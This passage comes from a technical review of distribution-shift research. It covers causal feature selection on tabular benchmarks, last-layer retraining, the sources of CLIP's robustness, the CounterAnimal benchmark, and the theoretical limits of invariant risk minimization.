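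Causal models were rarely more stable across domains than models trained on all the features, an advantage that might have justified their lower accuracy. In 7 of the 16 tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the old domains to the new one with all the features than with only the strictly causal ones. The strictly causal models had the smaller drop in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and they achieved it by predicting the most common label. The arguably causal set and the full set had indistinguishable drops in 15 tasks.

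Five tasks had anti-causal features, which causal theory treats as the risky ones. Adding them to the causal or arguably causal features also improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

Five algorithms designed to find invariance, including IRM and V-REx, could be run on the eight tasks that had enough training domains. They did not beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features on any of these tasks. Methods that try to identify causes from data usually returned nothing. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only the features common to every accepted subset, found causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm, PC, returned high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although Nastl and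 Hardt classify it as an effect.

Since some features may be in the wrong group, Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check whether such errors could have changed the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. In 13 of these tasks, no random subset significantly outperformed the full feature set.

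The exception was ASSISTments, a task in which a model predicts whether a student will answer a problem correctly on the first attempt, and the domains are schools. Some subsets of the features did better in new schools than the full set, and all of them left out the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. One possible reason is that the model learns unreliable rules for skills that were rare in training, but Nastl and Hardt leave the result unexplained. The result doesn't favor causal prediction, because the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

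Some evidence does favor using causal information. *CAFE* (2026) presents a system that uses an estimated causal graph to guide how it builds new features. On American census data, with training and test sets from different states or years, the system kept 91% to 95% of its original performance. A rival system guided by correlations did worse than the unprocessed features in two of the three shifts. This suggests that causal information can help in building features, but the study did not test whether to discard the non-causal ones.

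### Why using everything might work

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation. Suppose the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, so that domain e has the distribution

P_e(x, y) = w_e(x) · P(x, y), with w_e(x) > 0 for every x

For people with features x, the best guess is whichever label is more common among them. The weight w_e(x) changes how many people have those features but not which label is more common among them. The same predictor is therefore best in every domain, and a model that comes close to it in one domain will do well in the others. Methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, often come close to the best predictor on tabular data with a modest number of features.

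The argument requires every kind of person to appear in every domain. It does not apply to a cow on a beach if the training data contain no such pictures, because their weight in training is then zero. The weights must also depend only on the features. If they depend on the label too, as when a disease becomes more common, the probabilities change, although the best guess may not. In the earlier pneumonia example, the outbreak raises the chance of disease in a patient with the shadow from 7% to 47%, but the best guess is still "no pneumonia" because the chance is below 50%. Large changes in the relation between features and label can therefore go unnoticed if only accuracy is measured.

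By the same reasoning, dropping features can make a predictor less stable. Suppose that in every state, 80% of 40-year-olds who work full time have a high income, as do 20% of those who work part time. If half of 40-year-olds work full time in one state and 90% do in another, the chance of a high income given age alone is 50% in the first state and 74% in the second. The chance given both age and hours is the same in both states. Nastl and Hardt's causal set for income includes age but not hours worked, so the strictly causal predictor is less stable in this example.

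Non-causal features can also stand in for unrecorded causes. When Nastl and Hardt removed such features one at a time, several removals significantly reduced accuracy in the new domain. For example, marital status helped predict income across regions, and the hospital's identity helped predict sepsis. They suggest that marital status is linked to social and economic circumstances, and that hospitals serve populations with different risks.

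*When Shift Happens* (2025) found that standard methods remained strong in simulations with 50 features, even when many of the features were effects of the label. This suggests that ordinary training does not do well on tables simply because most columns are causes of the label. The paper emphasizes hidden confounding as an explanation.

#### Do ordinary networks already learn the stable features?

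For images, there is evidence that ERM learns the right features but gives them the wrong weights. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a method called deep feature reweighting to correct this. It works in three steps:

1. Train a network by ERM in the usual way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, which combines the network's features into a prediction.
3. Retrain the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group, where a group is a combination of label and spurious feature.

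A standard test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. ERM does poorly on the rare combinations of bird and background, but retraining only the last layer on balanced data greatly improves accuracy on the worst of the four combinations. Since the rest of the network does not change, ERM must have already learned to recognize both the birds and the backgrounds. This challenges IRM, which changes how the whole network learns.

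Later studies found that retraining helped even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using four image and text datasets. They found that retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out data had exactly the same balance of groups as the training data. Two methods that had seemed to work without group labels were indirectly rebalancing the groups. The experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the network's features behave differently on unseen data.

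The skeptics are right that learning stable features may not require a special training method, but choosing which features the model should rely on still requires information. Deep feature reweighting gets that information from examples of rare combinations, such as water birds on land. Rebalancing is impossible if the available data contain no such examples, as when every cow stands on grass.

#### The cost of a penalty

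Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, give a different explanation, in which the penalties work as designed but raise the error in the training environments too much. The error in a new environment is the error in the training environments plus the gap between the two. On WILDS, a benchmark of real distribution shifts, CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine problems. But ERM was more accurate in the new environments on seven of the nine, because CORAL lost so much accuracy in the training environments.

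Their remedy is to reduce the penalty only in ways that still let the training error reach a minimum. They report that this significantly improves CORAL, V-REx and one other method. The approach assumes that a single model can do well in both the old and the new environments. It would not help on Colored MNIST, where using color lowers the training error but causes the model to fail in the new environment.

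#### Label noise

Label noise is one difference between the datasets that may explain why IRM does much better than ERM on Colored MNIST but not on photographs. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are flipped at random, and Qiao and Low (2024) show in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that noise makes ERM more likely to rely on a spurious feature.

Suppose a network is large enough to memorize any training example that its general rule gets wrong. Let the spurious feature match the true label in a share γ of the n examples, let the stable feature always match it, and then flip each label with probability η. A network that uses the stable feature has to memorize the flipped examples, which number about nη. A network that uses the spurious feature has to memorize more, and the difference is

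n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.9, a model that uses the spurious rule must memorize 1,000 more examples than one that uses the stable rule when there is no label noise, but only 500 more when a quarter of the labels are flipped. Training tends to favor the solution with the smallest weights, and memorizing examples requires larger weights. Noise therefore reduces the advantage of learning the stable feature, which usually requires larger weights than the spurious one.

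Qiao and Low found that IRM, V-REx and a method that gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors resist this effect, and so generalized better in synthetic tests. On real datasets, these methods had no clear advantage over ERM, even with added label noise. Qiao and Low suggest that the failure caused by spurious correlations may be less pronounced in practice. The real-data experiments also start from pretrained networks.

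### What the skeptics concede

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every method, including ERM, rests on an assumption about the new environment that nobody can test in advance. ERM assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the old. They do not claim that ERM is unbeatable, and they doubt that some of their own datasets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labeled cartoons.

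Nastl and Hardt likewise accept the theorems about causal prediction, but they object that real tabular data is unlikely to satisfy the assumptions, which include a complete set of causes and a mechanism that stays the same everywhere. They note that social scientists rarely expect such uniformity. For example, smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but much less in California. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in new domains once the shift was strong enough.

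They conclude that proponents of causal methods bear the burden of proof and should provide real datasets on which these methods succeed. They suggest two places to look. One is a set of hospital records that researchers used in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home. Hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A model trained on these records could therefore predict that patients with asthma are at lower risk, which could lead hospitals to send home the patients who most need treatment.

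The other is a hospital database whose information system changed in 2008. Models trained on raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the change. Models whose inputs grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity lost surprisingly little accuracy. Nastl and Hardt add that this is evidence for causal modeling only if the groups reflect causal relationships.

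## The case for scale and broad data

DomainBed and TableShift compare methods while keeping the training data fixed. Advocates of scale would change the data instead. They expect an ordinary model to handle new situations if it has trained on a wide enough range of old ones, even if nobody specifies causes or penalizes unstable features. Olawale Salaudeen, a machine-learning researcher who disputes this view, describes a strong version of it in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) as the assumption that ordinary training will work reliably in practice if the dataset is very large.

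Broad data should help because mixing contexts weakens spurious correlations. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels. The animal's shape indicates the correct answer in 95% of the pictures, and the background does so in 98%, independently of the shape. For a cow on sand, the shape favors "cow" by 19 to 1 and the background favors "camel" by 49 to 1, so the probability of a cow is only 28%. Adding pictures from zoos, beaches and picture books until the background agrees with the animal only 60% of the time raises that probability to 93%, without anyone having to identify the spurious feature. Pfister and colleagues proved that pooled regression behaves in the same way.

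But this works only if the correlation varies across contexts. If cows stand on grass almost everywhere, pictures from a thousand sources will contain much the same correlation as pictures from one.

Broad data also makes the training distribution cover more of the situations a model will encounter. If the training set includes many pictures of cows on beaches, such pictures are no longer out of distribution, and the usual guarantee for empirical risk minimization (ERM) applies to them.

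### Effective robustness

High accuracy on new data does not by itself show that a model is robust, because models that do well on the old data usually do well on the new data too, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore proposes a measure called effective robustness. It is the model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that one would expect from its in-distribution accuracy:

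effective robustness of f = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

The function β is a curve fitted to the results of standard models. In most of this research, the old data are from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the standard models were trained only on it. The new data are often from ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce ImageNet's test set. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it.

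Here is an example with three invented models:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Expected on ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| B | 85% | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| C | 75% | 69% | 63% | 6 points |

C has higher effective robustness than B, but B is still the better choice for classifying the pictures in ImageNetV2. Effective robustness is more useful for finding out what makes models less sensitive to a shift than for choosing a model.

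Mixing a model's answers with random guesses can increase its effective robustness, because this lowers both in-distribution and OOD accuracy but also shrinks the gap between them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that a technique produces. None of the 204 models in that study scored highly on both measures.

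### What made CLIP robust?

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, did much better on these tests than earlier models. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the web to make each image's embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and CLIP picks the description with the closest embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labeled examples from the new task.

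*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and tested it on seven natural distribution shifts. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, they lost about 6 points of accuracy instead of 12.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible explanations for its robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. These were the amount of training data, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of written prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart.

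To isolate the effect of language, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs and this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP model with OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

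They also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become more robust. They first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted datasets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

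Changing the prompts improved effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive training on ImageNet gave little or no benefit. Fang and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the effect of dataset size. Those studies found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. Language matters indirectly, because captions allow training on varied web images without paying people to label them. I find the case against the other four explanations convincing, but it leaves open which property of the distribution matters. Fang and colleagues credit its diversity, but YFCC and ImageNet differ in many other ways. CLIP's training data might simply have contained pictures like those in the tests.

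### Pictures that resemble the test

Several standard tests use sketches, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, which are rare in ImageNet but common on the web. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) found that 3.1% of the images in one such test set, ImageNet-Sketch, had near duplicates in LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train CLIP models, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those with no similar training image.

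They then removed the look-alikes from a training set of about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet, deleting the 8.3 million images that were more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet. When they retrained CLIP on the rest, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Standard models with the same ImageNet accuracy, about 68%, would score roughly 14%. The look-alikes therefore explain only about 5 of CLIP's 36 points of effective robustness on this test.

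That seemed to settle the matter in CLIP's favor, but deleting the closest matches to a test sketch leaves many other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of the images in a similarly pruned dataset were still renditions. This time they tried to remove the whole style. They labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and used them to collect 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. They then trained CLIP from scratch on several datasets of this size and tested it on cleaned versions of the usual test sets:

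| Training data | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contains none. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so collecting more photographs would probably not recover the lost accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore reject their earlier interpretation and conclude that CLIP's apparent ability to generalize to new styles comes largely from training on those styles.

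The experiment damages the case for scale less than this suggests. The model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as ordinary CLIP on tests made of other photographs, including ones with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. The more photographs the model had seen, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on them. Someone who needs a model to recognize sketches may not care whether it generalizes to them or has already seen millions of them, though the distinction matters for pictures that are scarce on the web.

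Varied training data can also help models handle unseen styles. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares CLIP models trained on controlled mixtures of styles. Those trained on several styles did better on an unseen style than those trained mostly on natural images.

### CounterAnimal

The tests so far were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built one around the weaknesses of CLIP. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, tests whether CLIP relies on backgrounds. They made it as follows:

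1. Download 300 to 800 recent photographs of each of many animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and discard the unclear ones.
2. Label the background of each photograph by hand, as snow, grass, water and so on.
3. Run a small CLIP model on the photographs, and keep the animals for which its accuracy varies by more than 5 points between backgrounds.
4. For each of these animals, put the background with the highest accuracy in an "easy" group and the one with the lowest in a "hard" group.

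The resulting dataset has 45 kinds of animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model used in step 3 recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees. Across all the animals, its accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones.

Step 4 exaggerates that model's drop because it picks the model's best and worst backgrounds. Other CLIP models are a fairer test, and they all dropped too. The table shows how many points they lost between the easy and hard groups. The first two datasets are web collections without strict filtering, and the last two are strictly filtered.

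| Image network | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | DataComp-1B | DFN-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | 20.9 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | 17.6 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images reduced the drop by less than 2 points, while using the larger network reduced it by 3 to 7 points. ViT-bigG/14, an even larger network trained on LAION-2B, had a drop of 10.6 points. Filtering the data also helped, even though the filtered dataset, DataComp-1B, has only about half as many images as LAION-2B. These are absolute drops, which tend to shrink as accuracy rises, but Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness.

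Ordinary ImageNet models did better than many of the CLIP models. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 lost 10.0 points, and the best ImageNet model lost 7.7. These results don't show that ImageNet training is generally more robust, because CounterAnimal is biased against CLIP: it contains only animals and backgrounds that confused a CLIP model. ImageNet-A, one of the tests on which CLIP looks good, has the opposite bias because it includes only images that an ImageNet model got wrong.

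Wang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model with one stable and one spurious feature, that contrastive training will match captions to backgrounds if the two are strongly correlated and the background is prominent enough. To check this, they fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each class usually had its own background color. The contrastive loss gave no significant advantage over ordinary supervised training, even when the captions named the color. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that the loss is not the source of CLIP's robustness.

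Later work questions whether backgrounds explain the whole gap. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models on CounterAnimal with the backgrounds removed. For two of the strongest models, the gaps were nearly unchanged, at about 10% and 6%. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to other differences between the photographs, such as the viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species. For example, a vulture in a tree may be harder to recognize partly because its wings are folded. The paper proposes COVAR, a test that varies these factors systematically, and uses it to compare 18 versions of CLIP.

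CounterAnimal's figures are therefore best read as upper limits on how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. There is separate evidence that it relies on them somewhat. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, whose pictures are composites of birds and backgrounds, so the birds themselves do not differ between backgrounds. CLIP recognized 88.3% of water birds against water but 70.1% against land.

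Newer systems that attach CLIP's image network to a language model have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tested two of them, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on an easier version of CounterAnimal with 20 possible answers per picture. Accuracy was already low, and it fell by 8.3 points from 48.0% for MiniGPT-4 and by 10.0 points from 40.1% for LLaVA-1.5. Both models are old as of late 2026, so their results may not indicate much about today's best multimodal models.

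### Parameters, quantity and diversity

"Scale" can refer to a model's number of parameters, the amount of its training data, or the diversity of that data. The evidence is strongest for diversity.

Adding data without changing its distribution does little for effective robustness. The experiments with random subsets showed this, and quintupling LAION had only a small effect on the CounterAnimal drop. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) also found that removing about half of LAION-400M, mostly duplicates and very similar images, lowered CLIP's accuracy by less than one point on both ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch. More data is still valuable because it usually raises accuracy on old and new data together, as in the move from model A to model B above.

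The evidence on whether more parameters help is mixed. Fang and colleagues note that in OpenAI's original experiments, neither the size nor the architecture of a CLIP model affected its effective robustness on the ImageNet shifts. On CounterAnimal, however, larger networks did better. *From What to How* (2025) likewise found that larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at telling real members of a class from misleading images, such as those showing only something associated with the class. The more than 220 failures it identified also include other kinds. For example, CLIP can confuse the two meanings of "crane", or classify a picture by a word printed in it instead of by the object.

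In the experiments that held the quantity of data fixed, greater diversity improved accuracy under distribution shift. Replacing 13 million of 57 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that the robust CLIP models it examined all encoded many distinct concepts, which may be part of what a model gains from broad data.

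However, a model trained on a mixture of two sources has an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone, according to *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), as cited by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Adding a source that is poorly suited to a particular shift can therefore make the model less robust to that shift, which may be why filtering helped on CounterAnimal. Diversity is useful when it covers the variation the model will encounter, so someone still has to judge what that variation will be.

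### Adding invariance to a pretrained model

Causal methods and broad data can also work together. A pretrained model already has useful features, so an invariance method might only need to choose among them.

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024) begin *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models* with the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita, which web data does not seem to cover well. They trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features at three of the four locations and tested it at the fourth. Its accuracy averaged 60.2%, compared with 83.0% for classifiers trained at the test location itself. So even with features learned from 400 million images, accuracy was about 23 points lower when the classifier had not been trained at the test location.

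They also fine-tuned CLIP's image network on some of the species and tested it at new locations:

| Species | CLIP without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Included in fine-tuning | 33.9% | 63.6% |
| Not included | 34.5% | 24.6% |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled accuracy on the species it covered, but it damaged CLIP's ability to recognize the others.

The proposed remedy, CLIP-ICM, leaves CLIP's networks unchanged and removes part of their output. It assumes that an embedding is a linear mixture of invariant factors, such as the species, and factors that vary with the environment, such as the lighting. The method requires interventional data, examples in which the varying factors change while the invariant ones stay the same. It uses these examples to estimate a projection that keeps only the invariant part, then compares images with text descriptions within that part.

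The earlier sensor example, with A = X1 + X2 and B = X1 − X2, shows why interventions help so much. Raising the symptom, X2, by one unit while holding the cause, X1, fixed raises A by one and lowers B by one. Their sum does not change, so a method with data from this intervention can keep A + B and discard the rest. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has to find the same combination from differences between environments, with no record of what changed.

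Song and colleagues prove that a suitable projection exists under their assumptions, and give conditions under which the invariant predictor has a lower OOD risk than an ordinary one. They report significant improvements over CLIP on DomainBed and several variants of ImageNet. The method depends on the interventional data varying the factors that the projection should remove, such as lighting, because training gives no signal to remove a factor that stays constant.

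Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, add a training stage designed to promote invariance. They compile a list of class words and a list of environment words from LAION's captions. They delete the environment words from captions, so that "a cow on a beach" would become "a cow", and swap captions between images of the same class. They then train CLIP on both the altered and the original pairs. They prove that an idealized version of the training objective is equivalent to IRM if the latent factors for class and environment can be separated and the training data are unlimited.

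The table compares the resulting model, CLIP-IRM, with others on five image benchmarks. The ERM and IRM models were trained on each benchmark, while the other models were given only the class names.

| Model | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | NICO++ | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.8% | 78.4% | 68.0% | 79.6% | 47.4% | 71.8% |
| IRM | 84.7% | 78.1% | 68.2% | 79.7% | 47.3% | 71.6% |
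| CLIP | 97.7% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 88.7% | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| Gemini (early version) | 98.7% | 83.2% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 75.9% | 87.4% |
| CLIP-IRM, ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 78.8% | 83.9% | 87.7% | 72.7% | 83.6% |
| CLIP-IRM, ViT-L/14 | 98.6% | 83.3% | 88.3% | 91.8% | 78.1% | 88.0% |

Switching from ERM to IRM changes the average by 0.2 points, while switching to CLIP raises it by more than 12. Some of that gain probably comes from the paintings, cartoons and clip art in CLIP's training data, since PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet test such styles. On VLCS, which contains only photographs, CLIP does worse than ERM.

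The benefit of adding invariance to CLIP is smaller and less certain. The larger CLIP-IRM beats CLIP by 3.6 points on average. (Chen and colleagues report an average of 83.4% for CLIP, which would make the gain 4.6 points, but its five scores average 84.4%.) More than half of the gain comes from VLCS. The smaller CLIP-IRM does slightly worse than CLIP on average, so the size of the image network may explain part of the larger model's gain. CLIP-IRM also had an extra stage of training, so comparing it with zero-shot CLIP can't separate the effect of the invariance objective from that of the extra training.

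Their experiments with prompt tuning, which adjusts CLIP's prompts using a few labeled examples, come closer to a comparison with plain fine-tuning. They applied five tuning methods to both CLIP and CLIP-IRM. With all five, starting from CLIP-IRM improved accuracy on new datasets and on classes absent from the tuning data. With three, it also improved accuracy on classes included in the tuning data. The invariance training did not make CLIP worse at recognizing classes it had not been tuned on, whereas the fine-tuning on camera-trap images did.

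## Can invariant features be identified from the available environments?

Unlike CLIP-ICM, most invariance methods have no interventional data and must infer which features to discard from a few training environments. Even if some features keep the same relation to the label everywhere, a learner may be unable to distinguish them from features that were stable only during training. This is an identifiability problem. The invariant features are identifiable if the data and the assumptions would be enough to determine them given unlimited samples.

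### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze IRM, which looks for features on which a single classifier is best in every training environment. In their model, the data arise as follows:

1. The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment.
2. The invariant features z_c follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c, and the environmental features z_e follow one with mean y·μ_e. The distribution of z_c given y is the same everywhere, but μ_e and the variance of z_e depend on the environment.
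3. The learner observes x = f(z_c, z_e), where the mixing function f loses no information.

The learner also has unlimited examples and knows the label and environment of each one. The aim is to find the predictor that makes the best use of z_c and ignores z_e.

Let E be the number of training environments and d_e the number of environmental features. If f is linear, IRM finds the right predictor, which uses only invariant features, when E > d_e, apart from some exceptional cases. When E ≤ d_e and the environments' means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies IRM's constraint. IRM selects that predictor because it has lower training error than the right one.

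A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a picture has one invariant feature, the animal's shape, and two environmental ones, the greenness and brightness of the background. All three have variance 1 for a given label, and cows (y = +1) and camels (y = −1) are equally common. The means are:

| | Shape | Greenness | Brightness | Greenness + brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training country A | y | 2y | y | 3y |
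| Training country B | y | y | 2y | 3y |
| New country | y | −2y | −y | −3y |

Greenness and brightness each have a different relation to the label in the two training countries, but their sum has the same relation in both, so a classifier that combines shape with this sum satisfies IRM's constraint. It is right 99% of the time in training, compared with 84% for shape alone, so IRM selects it. But the classifier is right only 7% of the time in the new country. A third training country in which the sum had a different mean, such as 4y, would have shown that the sum's relation to the label can change.

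Each additional environment generally rules out one more combination of environmental features that IRM could keep. With 5 environments and 100 environmental features, IRM can keep 96 independent combinations, and eliminating them all would take 101 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor can satisfy the constraint using only environmental features and still beat the right predictor in training, if those features are informative enough. In the example, the sum of greenness and brightness alone predicts correctly 98% of the time.

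This requirement is milder than the one Arjovsky and colleagues proved, because it depends on the number of hidden environmental features, not on the number of pixels. It also helps explain why two environments were enough in the worked example and on Colored MNIST, which each have only one unstable feature. Photographs probably have many more. IRM can still be useful with fewer environments than the requirement calls for. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, which used a different model, it beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) with ten effects and only three environments.

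The problem remains even when the variables are named. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives three conditions under which the environments identify the true set of invariant variables. Omitting a member of the set must make the relation to the label vary between environments, adding a spurious variable must do the same, and spurious variables must be unable to compensate exactly for an omitted member. Finding the set may still take too long. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* proves that the search for an invariant set is NP-hard even when the data determine the answer.

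### A predictor that only looks invariant

If f is nonlinear, as it surely is for photographs, adding environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data, but everywhere else uses all the features with the same weights as ERM.

The trick works because high-dimensional data are concentrated in small regions. Suppose there are 100 environmental features, each with variance 1. A typical example then lies about 10 units from the mean for its class and environment. Suppose also that the predictor ignores the environmental features inside a ball with a radius of about 14 units around each of these means. Fewer than 4 in a million training examples fall outside the balls, so a training set of 10,000 pictures would probably contain no example to which the second rule applies.

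In a new environment whose means are 20 units from all the training means, examples typically lie about 22 units from the training means, so nearly all of them fall outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the relation between the environmental features and the label has reversed strongly enough, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

The second rule's IRM penalty is very small, because it shrinks with the square of the fraction of training examples outside the balls. The second rule is also more accurate than the invariant predictor on those few examples, so the overall objective can favor this false solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on differences in risk. They conclude that these methods need training environments that roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM should work about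 as well.

The proof shows that a bad solution exists, but not that a network would learn it, and training might well favor a simpler function that treats all inputs alike. The construction also depends on training environments that barely overlap, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. The result still rules out a general guarantee that every predictor with a low IRM penalty will be invariant in new environments.

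### What the practical version of IRM accepts

Kamath and colleagues found a simpler failure in IRMv1, the version of IRM that people train in practice. It arises because IRMv1 checks only for errors that rescaling its predictions would fix, whereas the original constraint requires that no other function of the features would do better.

Their example reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and color. Like the label, each bit is either +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Color disagrees 20% of the time in the first training environment, 25% in the second and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the solutions when the loss is half the squared error. The first two columns show how strongly each predictor favors the label that shape indicates, where 1 means certainty.

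| Predictor | Shape and color agree | They disagree | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on color even more than ERM does. Its predictor passes the test because two errors cancel out. In the first environment, the average label is 0.95 when shape and color agree and 0.38 when they disagree. The predictor outputs 0.96 and 0.29, which are slightly too high and too low, respectively. Scaling both predictions up would help when shape and color disagree and do equal harm when they agree. The original IRM rejects this predictor because a prediction of 0.29 corresponds to an average label of 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second.

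Adding more environments of the same kind does not fix this. The slope that IRMv1 penalizes is a linear function of how often color disagrees with the label, so if the slope is zero in two environments, it is zero in all of them. IRMv1 then selects the accepted predictor with the lowest training error. As long as color disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in every training environment, that is the predictor in the table. IRMv1 would select the right predictor if the average disagreement rate across training environments were between 29% and 71%.

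The practical damage is limited because all three predictors in the table choose the label that shape indicates, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST images with these error rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. The gap the theory predicts became more apparent with a network that processed shape and color separately. At the original error rates, IRMv1 was clearly better than ERM.

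Finite samples can also make IRMv1's exact constraint rule out the correct predictor. In an example with three environments, the correct predictor satisfies the constraint, but changing the error rates by half a percentage point or less, as sampling noise might, leaves only the predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate penalty tolerates such noise, but the user has to choose its strength.

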